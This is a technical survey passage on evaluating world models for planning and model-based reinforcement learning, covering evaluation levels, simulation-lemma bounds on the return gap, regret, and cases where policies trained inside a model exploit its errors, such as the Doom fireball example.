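In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the reversal to the planning cost. In the two more accurate models, latent distance stops increasing once two positions are about 80 units apart and eventually declines, so the planner can lower its cost by moving away from the goal. Singh replaced this cost with the distance between positions decoded from the latents, without retraining the models. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88% for the more accurate of the two and from 14% to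 70% for the other. With the new cost, the better predictor was again the better planner, though this result rests on two checkpoints, one seed each, in one environment. Even a perfect predictor can fail on distant goals. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, planning with the real simulator in place of the model still failed when the target lay beyond the imagined rollout.

Some of the mismatch comes from measuring the loss over one step, on recorded actions. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a new model, SALT, whose one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as large. SALT still had the higher mean success in all four environments, and on Push-T it had the lower error once both models predicted from their own predictions.

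*What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) measures error separately on logged trajectories and on the actions a planner selects. HWM, a hierarchical model, and a second model had similar errors on logged Push-T data (2.81 and 2.89), but HWM had a much larger error on the planner's actions. Error on the planner's actions is still not enough to judge a model, because a reduced version of the second model kept this error low but succeeded less often than the full version.

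*AnyGoal* (2026) warns that a model that generates images can have a low rollout error and still miss small changes that determine whether the task succeeds. If a gripper closes just short of a handle, for example, the image differs from a successful grasp by only a few pixels.

### A ladder of evaluation levels

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that the evidence for a world model should match its intended use. Their position paper arranges existing tests on a ladder:

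| Level | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the output looks realistic |
| L1 | Whether predictions match held-out recordings |
| L2 | Whether the rollout fits the instruction and the scene |
| L3 | Whether it obeys basic physics and geometry |
| L4 | Whether changing the action changes the outcome correctly |
| L5 | Whether predicted rewards, values and successes are accurate |
| L6 | Whether the model ranks fixed policies as reality does |
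| L7 | Whether planning or training with the model improves decisions |

Prediction loss belongs at L1. It compares the model's prediction with what happened after the recorded action, but a planner needs to know what would happen after other actions from the same state. L4 is the first level to test those predictions directly. Yu and colleagues object to papers that use lower-level scores to support claims about control, though they accept that these scores may correlate with usefulness in some settings and don't object to judging a video generator by its videos.

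They reviewed roughly forty works on policy learning, policy evaluation and synthetic data, and found that L1 and L7 were the levels tested most often. When a work reports only those two levels, it is unclear how much of a policy's success is due to the world model, since the optimizer, the reward model and the data also contribute. Essentially none of the works reported the exploitability gap, their term for the return gap of a plan or policy optimized against the model. They based the count on the metrics listed in their own tables and did not fully audit every appendix.

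Yu and colleagues ask developers to state a model's intended tasks, policies, action interface, horizon and use, and then report a profile of scores. If a benchmark needs a single number, they suggest setting it to zero when the model fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that attractive videos can't make up for the failure. Their example thresholds, which they call illustrative, include 75% accuracy in ranking pairs of policies for tabletop manipulation. The order of the levels is also a judgment about the strength of evidence, and the paper doesn't test which levels best predict planning success.

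Their minimum for real robots is much smaller. It requires a few alternative actions from matched starting states, three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check on whether the plans the model scores highest succeed when executed.

### Loss as a cheap screen

Prediction loss is still worth computing because a stalled loss can reveal a broken pipeline before anyone runs a planner. Singh's first reimplementation of LeWorldModel gave the predictor only one action from each block of five. Training loss settled at about 0.30 in the first epoch and fell by less than 4% over the next nine. After Singh corrected the action input and three other data-processing conventions, the held-out loss was 36 times lower. The loss value can also be wrong, though, as in the same project, where a normalization layer inflated the validation loss by up to 300 times.

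Prediction loss is more informative when compared with simple baselines. Cheung and He decoded predicted latents into physical positions and compared the errors with those of a rule that continues the current motion. The learned model did worse than the rule on a cube-manipulation task. They also replaced each true action with one from another transition, which multiplied the error by 29 on Push-T and 16 on TwoRoom, but only by 2.1 on the cube task. A small increase suggests that the model makes little use of the action, which is a warning sign for planning.

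Testers can also check any such measure against planning success before relying on it. *VIScore* (2026) does this for several diagnostics of latent models, using checkpoints, training methods and datasets that were not used to develop its own score. Cheung and He's results suggest using loss cautiously, to reject models with clearly higher loss on the same task with the same encoder, and then running the planner on several of the remaining checkpoints, including some that don't have the lowest loss.

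## Bounding the gap from model error with the simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between the return a model predicts for a policy and the policy's real return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how an agent should explore an unknown environment.

The lemma compares two Markov decision processes, the environment and the model, which share their states, actions and discount factor γ. The same policy runs in both. Let R(s) be the average reward the policy receives in state s, and P(s′|s) the probability that it moves from s to s′. R̂ and P̂ are the model's versions. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe how wrong the model is:

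ε_R = the largest |R(s) − R̂(s)| over all states

ε_T = the largest Σ_s′ |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)| over all states

The sum in the second line is the L1 distance between two distributions. If a push topples a bottle 10% of the time and the model predicts 7%, the L1 distance is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, because the model's probability is 0.03 too low for "topples" and 0.03 too high for "stays upright".

Write V(s) for the policy's average discounted return from state s in the environment, and V̂(s) for the same quantity in the model. The lemma says that for every state

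|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The same bound applies to the return gap, since Ĵ and J are averages of V̂ and V over start states. If rewards run up to R_max instead of 1, the transition term is multiplied by R_max, as in the version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

### Why the horizon enters squared

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward now and the discounted value of what comes next: V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s) V(s′). The model's values satisfy the same equation with R̂ and P̂. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), and the difference falls into three parts:

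V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward difference is at most ε_R. The sum at the end averages the value error over next states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. The sum in the middle takes a small trick. P and P̂ both add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) changes nothing. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so after subtracting the midpoint, no value is further than 1/(2(1−γ)) from zero. The middle sum is then at most γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)), and

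D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Solving for D gives the lemma.

1/(1−γ) is often called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the largest possible return. It appears twice in the transition term because a wrong transition can put the policy in a worthless state instead of the best one, losing up to 1/(1−γ) in future reward, and the model can make such a mistake again at every step. A reward error also recurs at every step, but each one changes the return by at most its own size. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 therefore adds 1 to the bound, and a transition error of 0.01 adds 49.5.

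### A bound that no other can improve on

With ε_T = 0.05, the lemma bounds the gap by 247.5, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. The bound is this loose because the recursion adds another ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, regardless of how much the model has already misplaced. After 40 steps the total reaches an L1 distance of 2, the most by which any two distributions can differ, but the recursion keeps adding to it.

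Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking what the two processes still have in common. The overlap of two distributions p and q is Σ min(p_i, q_i). Both distributions sum to 1, so the amount by which p exceeds q in some places equals the amount by which q exceeds p in others, and each amount is half the L1 distance. Hence

overlap = 1 − (L1 distance)/2.

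The environment and the model start in the same state, so their overlap M_0 is 1. At step t they share some probability in each state, M_t in total. From any one state, their next-step distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2, so at least that fraction of the shared probability is still shared one step later:

M_{t+1} ≥ (1 − ε_T/2) M_t, and therefore M_t ≥ (1 − ε_T/2)^t.

(This step needs the smallest one-step overlap over all states. The paper prints a maximum there, apparently a slip, and the result stands because every state satisfies the limit.)

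Now compare the rewards at step t. Where the processes overlap, their rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere the worst case is that one process earns 1 and the other earns 0. The difference is at most (1 − M_t) + ε_R M_t, and summing over steps with the discount gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.

| ε_T | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
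|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two bounds nearly agree for small errors. Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is the straight-line approximation to their bound near zero error, so no linear bound can be tighter there. Their bound never exceeds 100, but 71 out of 100 is still a weak guarantee.

The bound can't be improved, because the gap equals it in the following example. The environment has two states, and each leads only to itself. The policy earns 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The model reduces the good state's reward to 1 − ε_R and moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The value of the good state is 1/(1−γ) in the environment and (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)) in the model, and the difference is exactly the bound.

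The model in this example is too pessimistic, but the lemma's conditions are symmetric, so the model and the real environment can swap roles. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step that it keeps hold of a cup. In reality it drops the cup for good with probability 0.005 per step, but the model predicts that it never does. Then ε_T = 0.01. The model forecasts a return of 100, the robot averages 66.9, and the gap is the full 33.1. A thousand recorded steps of holding the cup would contain about five drops. A constant risk of losing all future reward has the same effect as lowering the discount factor, in this case from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985.

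### Plans of a fixed length

Lobel and Parr also prove both bounds for a fixed number of steps H without a discount, and they let the policy depend on the step. An action sequence counts as such a policy, one that ignores the state, so the results apply to a plan that the robot executes without replanning. The simulation lemma becomes

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ H ε_R + H(H−1) ε_T/4

and the tight bound becomes H − (1−ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1−ε_T/2)^H). For ε_T = 0.05 and ε_R = 0 they give:

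| Steps H | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 30.6 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 123.8 | 63.2 |

Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 20 doubles the maximum possible return and roughly quadruples the bound on the gap between imagined and real return. Luo and colleagues give this quadratic growth as the reason some methods only roll the model out for fewer than 10 steps at a time. A model whose forecasts are good enough over 10 steps may be of little use over 100, even though its one-step error is the same.

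### From the gap to regret

The lemma is about one policy in two worlds. Someone choosing a policy with the model needs to compare two policies in one world, the real one. Let π* be the policy with the highest real return and π̂ the one with the highest imagined return. Adding and subtracting the imagined returns splits the regret:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

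The bracket in the middle is zero or negative, because π̂ looks best in the model. So the regret is at most the model's underrating of the best policy plus its overrating of the chosen one. (If the planner fails to find the model's best policy, the middle bracket can be positive, by at most the amount the planner fell short in the model.)

The return gap on the chosen policy measures only how much the model overrates that policy. Suppose a careful way of pushing a block earns 60 and the model predicts 60, while a faster way earns 90 and the model predicts 55. The planner picks the careful push, so the return gap is zero but the regret is 30, and a tester who measured only the gap would miss the model's error. Detecting that the model underrates the faster push requires running a good policy that the planner didn't choose, such as a scripted controller or the actions from a human demonstration,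 in both the model and the environment.

Applying the lemma to each part separately doubles the bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the doubled bound is 99 with the original lemma and 66.2 with the tight version, out of a possible 100. At ε_T = 0.05, even the doubled tight bound exceeds 100, so although the tight bound is the best possible for one policy, it gives no information about which of two policies is better.

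The doubled bound is loose partly because it adds the sizes of the two errors and ignores their signs. An error common to all policies cancels in the exact sum but enters the bound twice.

### An exact account along real trajectories

The bounds are loose partly because they assume the worst case at every step. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an equation for the gap instead of a bound. The paper is about teams of agents that learn inside a world model while keeping a safety cost under a limit. It states the result for cost, but the algebra is the same for reward.

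Let V̂_k(s) be the model's forecast of the return over the next k steps from state s. Suppose the robot acts in the real environment for t steps, and the model then forecasts the other H − t from the state the robot has reached. Let F_t be that forecast, discounted back to the start and averaged over real runs. F_0 is the imagined return Ĵ, and F_H is zero because there is nothing left to forecast. Moving from F_t to F_{t+1} replaces one imagined step with a real one, and the change is

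F_t − F_{t+1} = γ^t × average of [R̂ + γ (E_P̂ V̂_{H−t−1} − E_P V̂_{H−t−1})],

where E_P̂ averages over the model's next states and E_P over the real ones. When these changes are added up, everything on the left cancels except F_0 − F_H = Ĵ. Subtracting the real return leaves

Ĵ − J = Σ_t γ^t × average of [(R̂ − R) + γ (E_P̂ V̂_{H−t−1} − E_P V̂_{H−t−1})].

The equation averages only over states and actions that the real system visits, so the model's behavior elsewhere affects the result only through its forecasts V̂. A transition error matters only to the extent that it changes the forecast for the remaining steps, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

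A tester can use the equation to find where in an episode the gap arises. For example, in an undiscounted task that pays 1 for success at the end, the model might give a fixed plan a 90% chance of success at the start, still 90% after the reaching movement, and 30% after the first contact with the block. If that drop averages 0.6 over many runs, the contact step adds 0.6 to the gap. The forecasts have to be for the original plan, because after replanning a drop may come from the new plan rather than from model error.

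Shmueli and Shperberg tried to estimate the reward and transition parts from recorded data. For the transition part, they compared a learned critic's value at the state inferred from the real observation with the critic's mean value over eight next states sampled from the model. In a simulated StarCraft battle between two squads of eight, the predicted cost per step was off by less than 1% of the real cost. The transition part was 7% to 8% of the critic's value and had the same sign as the gap. The model therefore predicted costs accurately, but the next states it predicted were too favorable.

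On HalfCheetah the estimates accounted for much less of the gap. They added up to about 0.002 over a 14-step window, while the measured gap was 0.020 and varied by about that much between three runs. The equation is exact, but these estimates averaged over stored data instead of runs from the imagined start states, and used a critic in place of V̂.

When a forecast ends in a critic's value, the critic's error at the state the real system reaches adds another term, also weighted by γ^H.

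### Average errors and different constants

Bounds on the size of each part follow from the exact equation. If the rewards lie in [0,1], the forecast V̂ can change by at most its own range times the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Let ε_P be a limit on the total variation distance averaged over the states the real system visits, and let ε_R now limit the average reward bias at each step. Then, without a discount,

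|Ĵ − J| ≤ H ε_R + H(H−1) ε_P/2.

The coefficient here is twice that of the H(H−1) ε_T/4 above because this bound uses total variation, which is half of L1, so the two have the same form. The error is now an average over visited states, whereas the lemma used the worst state anywhere. Luo and colleagues object to the worst-case error bound because it is hard to achieve or assess in practice. The assumed range of rewards must still cover every reward the model predicts, including in imagined states that the real system never enters.

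Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, instead average the error over states visited in the model. They bound the regret of the model's best policy, π̂, by 2γ/(1−γ)² times the sum of two average total variation errors, one over the states that π* visits in the model and one over the states that π̂ visits there. The first error limits how much the model can underestimate π*'s return, and the second how much it can overestimate π̂'s. However, a tester doesn't know π* and can't check what would really have happened in an imagined state.

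Rigter and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by considering the exploration policy that seeks out the largest model error. No policy gives a higher average error, so twice that error bounds the sum of both parts for any reward function. Their method, WAKER, applies this by estimating the model's error in each variant of an environment and collecting more data from the variants where the error is highest. The bound does not have to be small for this to work. In their experiments, the resulting policies were more robust than those of several baselines.

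Luo and colleagues present a version that averages over the training data, and this one is closest to the loss that developers minimize. It measures transition error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that maximum-likelihood training reduces. Let ε_m be its average over the data, and let ε_π limit the divergence between the tested policy and the policy that collected the data in any state. Then for rewards up to 1

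|V − V̂| ≤ √2 γ √ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2 √ε_π/(1−γ)².

The policy part of the bound accounts for states the data never covered, which also cause problems when a policy trains inside the model. With γ = 0.99, this part passes 100 as soon as ε_π exceeds 0.0000125. For two Gaussian policies with the same spread, staying within that limit means their average actions can differ by at most half a percent of a standard deviation, and any policy worth training will differ by more.

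For someone comparing papers, the factors in front of the transition error look inconsistent:

| Version | Transition error measured as | Factor for one policy | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | Largest L1 distance | γ/(2(1−γ)²) | 4,950 |
| Shmueli and Shperberg | Average total variation, real states | γ/(1−γ)² | 9,900 |
| Rigter and colleagues | Average total variation, imagined states | 2γ/(1−γ)² | 19,800 |
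| Luo and colleagues | Square root of average KL, training data | √2 γ/(1−γ)² | 14,001 |

The first two rows agree once total variation is converted to L1. Rigter and colleagues' factor is twice as large. Skipping the proof step that subtracts the midpoint gives this larger factor. Bounds in KL use Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2). According to Lobel and Parr, the older analysis by Kearns and Singh limited the error in each next-state probability separately, so the L1 error could be as large as their limit times the number of states.

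Averaging the model error doesn't make the bound usable, at least in the one case tested. With γ = 0.99 and 14 imagined steps, Shmueli and Shperberg's bound is 13.1 ε_R + 83.2 ε_P, while the largest possible gap is 13.1, so the bound is useless whenever ε_P exceeds 0.16. Their upper estimate of ε_P on HalfCheetah was 0.73. This estimate would be above zero even for a perfect model, because it compares the model's prediction with a state inferred after seeing the next observation. Pinsker's inequality gave an upper bound on ε_P above 1, the maximum possible total variation distance.

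The gap, by contrast, was easy to measure. The model underpredicted the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, and by about a third under Shmueli and Shperberg's standard training rule. They therefore adjust the penalty on cost according to the cost of real episodes, rather than relying on a safety margin computed from model error.

### Deterministic models and learned rewards

Comparing probabilities works poorly for models that predict a single next state, as most latent planners do. If the model predicts that the block will land at 10.0 cm and it lands at 10.1 cm, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so the L1 distance is 2, the same as if the model had predicted that the block would land on the floor. With ε_T = 2 and γ = 0.99, even the tight bound allows a gap of 99.

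*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between states instead. It extends a 2018 analysis by Asadi, Misra and Littman, which assumed the true reward was known, to models that also learn the reward. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one, and ε_rew the largest reward error. The method also needs Lipschitz constants, which limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action change from one state to another. If the policy takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the next states are at most L_f d apart and the rewards differ by at most L_r d. L_π limits how much the policy's action changes between nearby states.

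Let e_t be the distance between the imagined and the real state after t steps. The policy acts a little differently in the two states, so the existing error can stretch by a factor of up to L = L_f(1 + L_π) before the model adds its own new error:

e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε_dyn

A state error of e_t changes the reward by at most L_r(1 + L_π) e_t. Summing over all steps gives, as long as γL < 1,

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γ L_r(1+L_π) ε_dyn / ((1−γ)(1−γL)).

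The reward part is the same as in the simulation lemma. The dynamics part depends heavily on L. With γ = 0.99, L = 0.9 and L_r(1+L_π) = 1, the factor on ε_dyn is about 908. At L = 1, where old errors neither shrink nor grow, 1 − γL equals 1 − γ, so the factor rises to 9,900 and again scales with the squared horizon. Just above L = 1.01, there is no bound. L is well above that in robot manipulation, because a millimetre's error in a pusher's position can determine whether it touches the block, which changes the outcome by centimetres.

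*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* bounds regret over a finite horizon even when errors grow, with the same factor of 2 as above, but the bound rises quickly with the horizon. If errors grow by 10% per step and γ = 0.99, the part of the bound that depends on the rollout length H rises by a factor of about 19 when H goes from 10 to 30. It would rise by a factor of about 8.5 if errors added up without growing.

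Timor and colleagues conclude that a good latent representation keeps L_f, L_r and L_π small. Their proof uses the constants of the true dynamics and reward, but it works equally well with those of the learned model, which are the ones a developer can control. They also warn that a smoother representation may increase ε_dyn, which could cancel the benefit.

The bound held in all 525 small test problems with deterministic dynamics, as a proven bound should. The median ratio of the bound to the real gap was 29 on linear control problems and 286 on synthetic ones, though in a few cases the bound was almost exact. A developer who computes the bound can't know how close it is to the real gap.

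The separation of reward and dynamics error is more useful. Reward data often cost more than transitions, for instance when people have to label outcomes, and a developer has to split a budget between the two. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponents α for the dynamics and β for the reward, and minimize the bound. The best split is

N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) · K · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew), with K = γ L_r(1+L_π)/(1−γL),

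where N is the number of samples, c is the cost per sample, and the errors are those reached at the best split. In a synthetic control task, ten times more data cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%.

K is the weak point. Computing it from the worst-case constants made the recommended ratio about 2,000 times too high in the median linear control problem. When the researchers replaced those constants with the measured sensitivity of the policy's value to each kind of error, the prediction was typically within 6% on their 18 nonlinear test cases, which had value functions of known form. Measuring the sensitivity requires evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which may be impractical for a large system.

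The bound also doesn't distinguish random reward errors from systematic ones, although their effects differ. Timor and colleagues show that when a policy learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, zero-mean reward noise leaves the average update correct, and using more rollouts reduces the noise's effect. A systematic bias generally pushes the update in the wrong direction, and averaging over more rollouts doesn't correct it.

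### Using the lemma in a test

The tight bound also gives the smallest model error that can cause a given gap. With γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, an ε_T of about 0.02, which means misplacing 1% of the probability at each step, can cause a gap of 50 out of 100. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the model is bad at one-step prediction, and a developer who looks for large one-step errors may find none.

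To measure how the gap depends on the horizon H, an evaluator can forecast the same plans from the same start states over 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, execute them, and plot the gap against H. A constant reward bias makes the gap grow in proportion to H, while accumulating transition errors can make it grow with the square of H until it levels off. An error in a terminal value doesn't accumulate. The shape of the curve is only weak evidence of which error is responsible, because the lemma gives an upper limit on how fast transition errors can widen the gap, and they may widen it more slowly or not at all.

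A tester can also use the exact equation to choose where to measure model error. The overrating depends on the errors in states that the chosen policy visits in the real environment, weighted by how much each error changes the forecast. The underrating depends on the same weighted errors in states that a good reference policy visits. Held-out recordings can substitute for either set of states only if the recorded behaviour resembles that of the policy in question.

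The bound is rarely worth computing. It can be informative for problems with few enough states to estimate every transition probability, or for short plans in systems where errors shrink over time. Even in these cases, a bound based on average errors holds only for a policy fixed in advance, and choosing the policy with the highest predicted return adds a bias that the bound does not include. For most learned models, one learns more about the return gap by executing twenty plans than by computing a bound from the prediction error.

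## Testing policies that were trained inside the model

A policy that trains inside a world model changes as it trains, and so do the states it visits. The model usually stays fixed, or its developers refit it only at long intervals. The trouble develops in steps:

1. Developers fit the model to recordings of some earlier policy, so its low average error describes the states in those recordings.
2. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a higher imagined return.
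3. The changed policy reaches states that the recordings contain rarely or never.
4. The model has to extrapolate there, and some of its predictions are too favourable. Those predictions raise the imagined return, so training pushes the policy further towards them.
5. The error on the recordings stays exactly where it was, because neither the model nor the recordings have changed.

A planner faces the same problem at each decision, but if it replans, each new search at least starts from a real observation. A policy can go through thousands of updates in the model before it receives a real observation.

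### A shortcut through a wall

In one example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid. A wall fills the middle column except for its bottom cell. The robot starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner, with discount factor γ = 0.95. An episode ends at the goal or after 50 moves. In the recordings, the robot always goes down the left side, along the bottom row and up the right side, which takes 12 moves and gives a discounted return of 0.95^11 ≈ 0.57.

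The recordings never show the robot pushing against the top cell of the wall, and the model wrongly predicts that this cell is open. All its other predictions are correct. In the model, walking straight to the right takes 4 moves and earns 0.86. In the environment, the robot reaches the wall and pushes against it until time runs out. As training goes on, the policy takes the shortcut in a growing share of episodes:

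| Episodes with the shortcut | Imagined return | Real return | Wrong predictions on the recordings | Wrong predictions on the policy's own real moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0% | 98% |

Suppose the top cell really is open and the model predicts a wall there. The policy loses 0.29 per episode by taking the long way round, but the return gap is zero, as with the underrated faster push. Running the trained policy and refitting the model would fix the false opening, because the new data would contain 49 failed pushes per episode, but it wouldn't fix the false wall, because the policy never goes to that cell.

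### Monsters that never fire

In the best-known real case, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent for a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The training data came from 10,000 episodes played by a random policy. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to make it survive longer, using only these predictions.

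In some episodes of early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs. In others, it moved in a particular way that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither happens in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this as a case of the controller playing the model instead of the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why their controller could do well inside the model but fail in the real environment. The controller visited states far from the training data, where the model was wrong. It also received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

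To counter this, they made the model more random. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, and a temperature τ controls how widely the simulation samples from it. At a low temperature, the simulation nearly always produces the most likely outcome. Raising the temperature makes fireballs move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran it in the actual game for 100 episodes. The ± figures give the spread of the scores.

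| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 | |

A developer who saw only the imagined scores would choose τ = 0.10, whose controller did worse in the game than random play. One who chose the smallest gap would take τ = 1.30, whose controller scored about 340 time steps lower in the game than the one trained at τ = 1.15. Only the scores in the game identify the best setting, so developers have to tune the temperature by testing in the real environment.

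Ha and Schmidhuber report that at τ = 0.10 the monsters fail to fire whatever the agent does, because the simulation never samples the outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost any policy would get a near-perfect score there, so this result differs somewhat from the exploit in the early experiments. Running the random policy inside the model would have shown whether the score depended on training. If an untrained policy scores near the maximum, the model is too easy for any policy, whereas if only the trained policy does, it is probably exploiting a flaw in the model.

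### Collecting data where the new policy goes

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out how much the mismatch can cost. "Agnostic" means that they don't assume that any model in the developer's class matches the real system. They first analyse the usual procedure, which fits a model once to data from some exploration policy and then optimizes a policy π̂ in it. Let ε be the model's average L1 error on the data, and π′ any policy one would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

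J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ (optimizer's shortfall in the model) + γ/(2(1−γ)²) · (c_π̂ + c_π′) · ε.

The factor c_π is the discounted share of time that π spends on a state-action pair divided by that pair's share of the data, taken at the pair where this ratio is largest. In the grid, the fully trained policy spends about 95% of its discounted time pushing against the wall. If one recorded transition in a thousand were such a push, c_π̂ would be about 950. If none were, c_π̂ would be infinite and the bound would be uninformative.

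The factor c_π′ is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that mostly visits states where data are scarce. But c_π̂ comes from the procedure, because the developer collects the data before π̂ exists. Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to be common in practice, because the model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the optimizer then favors policies that visit those states.

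Their alternative extends DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, a method from imitation learning. In each round, half of the new data comes from running the current policy in the real system and half from the exploration distribution, for example an expert's runs. The developer refits the model to everything collected so far and optimizes a new policy in it. The bound becomes

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ (average shortfall) + γ/(1−γ)² · c_π′ · ε̄,

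where ε̄ is the model's average error on each round's data. The factor c_π̂ has gone, because half the data now measures the model's error where π̂ goes. The exploration half is there for errors like the false wall. Ross and Bagnell keep the two halves equal because the model could otherwise fit the learned policies' data well and ignore the rest.

The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, or a random mixture of them, but not necessarily the last one, and finding the best requires executing them all. It also requires that some model in the class can fit the combined data. If none can, the method may fail, but the high training error will reveal the problem, whereas fitting a model only once can give a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

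Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, averaging over 20 repetitions. The iterative method beat the single fit with each of three sources of exploration data. On the hovering task, the single fit worked well with only one of those sources. Another iterative method, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled.

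### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put the policy's movement into the bound as a separate quantity. Let ε_m be the model's average total variation error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and ε_π the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' actions in any state. After combining terms, their bound on the return gap is

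Ĵ − J ≤ r_max · (2γ ε_m + 4 ε_π)/(1−γ)².

Like the similar bound from Luo and colleagues, this one is too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the policy part alone passes 100 once the new policy differs from the old one in 1 of every 400 actions. The bound is this loose because the proof assumes nothing about how well the model generalizes. The proof compares the new policy in the model with the old policy in reality, then compares the old and new policies in reality, and adds a penalty for the difference between the policies both times.

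When the model runs for a whole episode, the bound on the gap between imagined and real return grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. Janner and colleagues instead use *branched rollouts*, which start from a state that an earlier policy reached in the real environment and run the current policy in the model for k steps. Errors then accumulate over only k steps, and each rollout starts from a state that resembles the training data.

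Suppose we can measure the model's error under the current policy, ε_m′, instead of inferring it from ε_m. The branched return then exceeds the real return by at most

2 r_max · [γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + k ε_m′/(1−γ)].

The left part shrinks as k grows, because the old policy's choice of starting states matters less, while the right part grows with every imagined step. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best k is 11 if ε_m′ is 0.09, and 69 if it is 0.05. If ε_m′ is at least as large as ε_π, the best k is zero.

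Without a measurement of ε_m′, the proof has to use ε_m + 2ε_π in its place. This is always larger than ε_π, so the bound is always smallest when the model is not used. Even with the measurement, the bound for the 69-step rollout is about 1,690, while the maximum return is 100. The bound can help to choose k, but it is too loose to estimate the size of the gap.

Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data, kept optimizing the policy without retraining the models, and measured each model's loss on the intermediate policies. The loss rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data. A tester can repeat this experiment to find how far a policy can move before a model needs new data.

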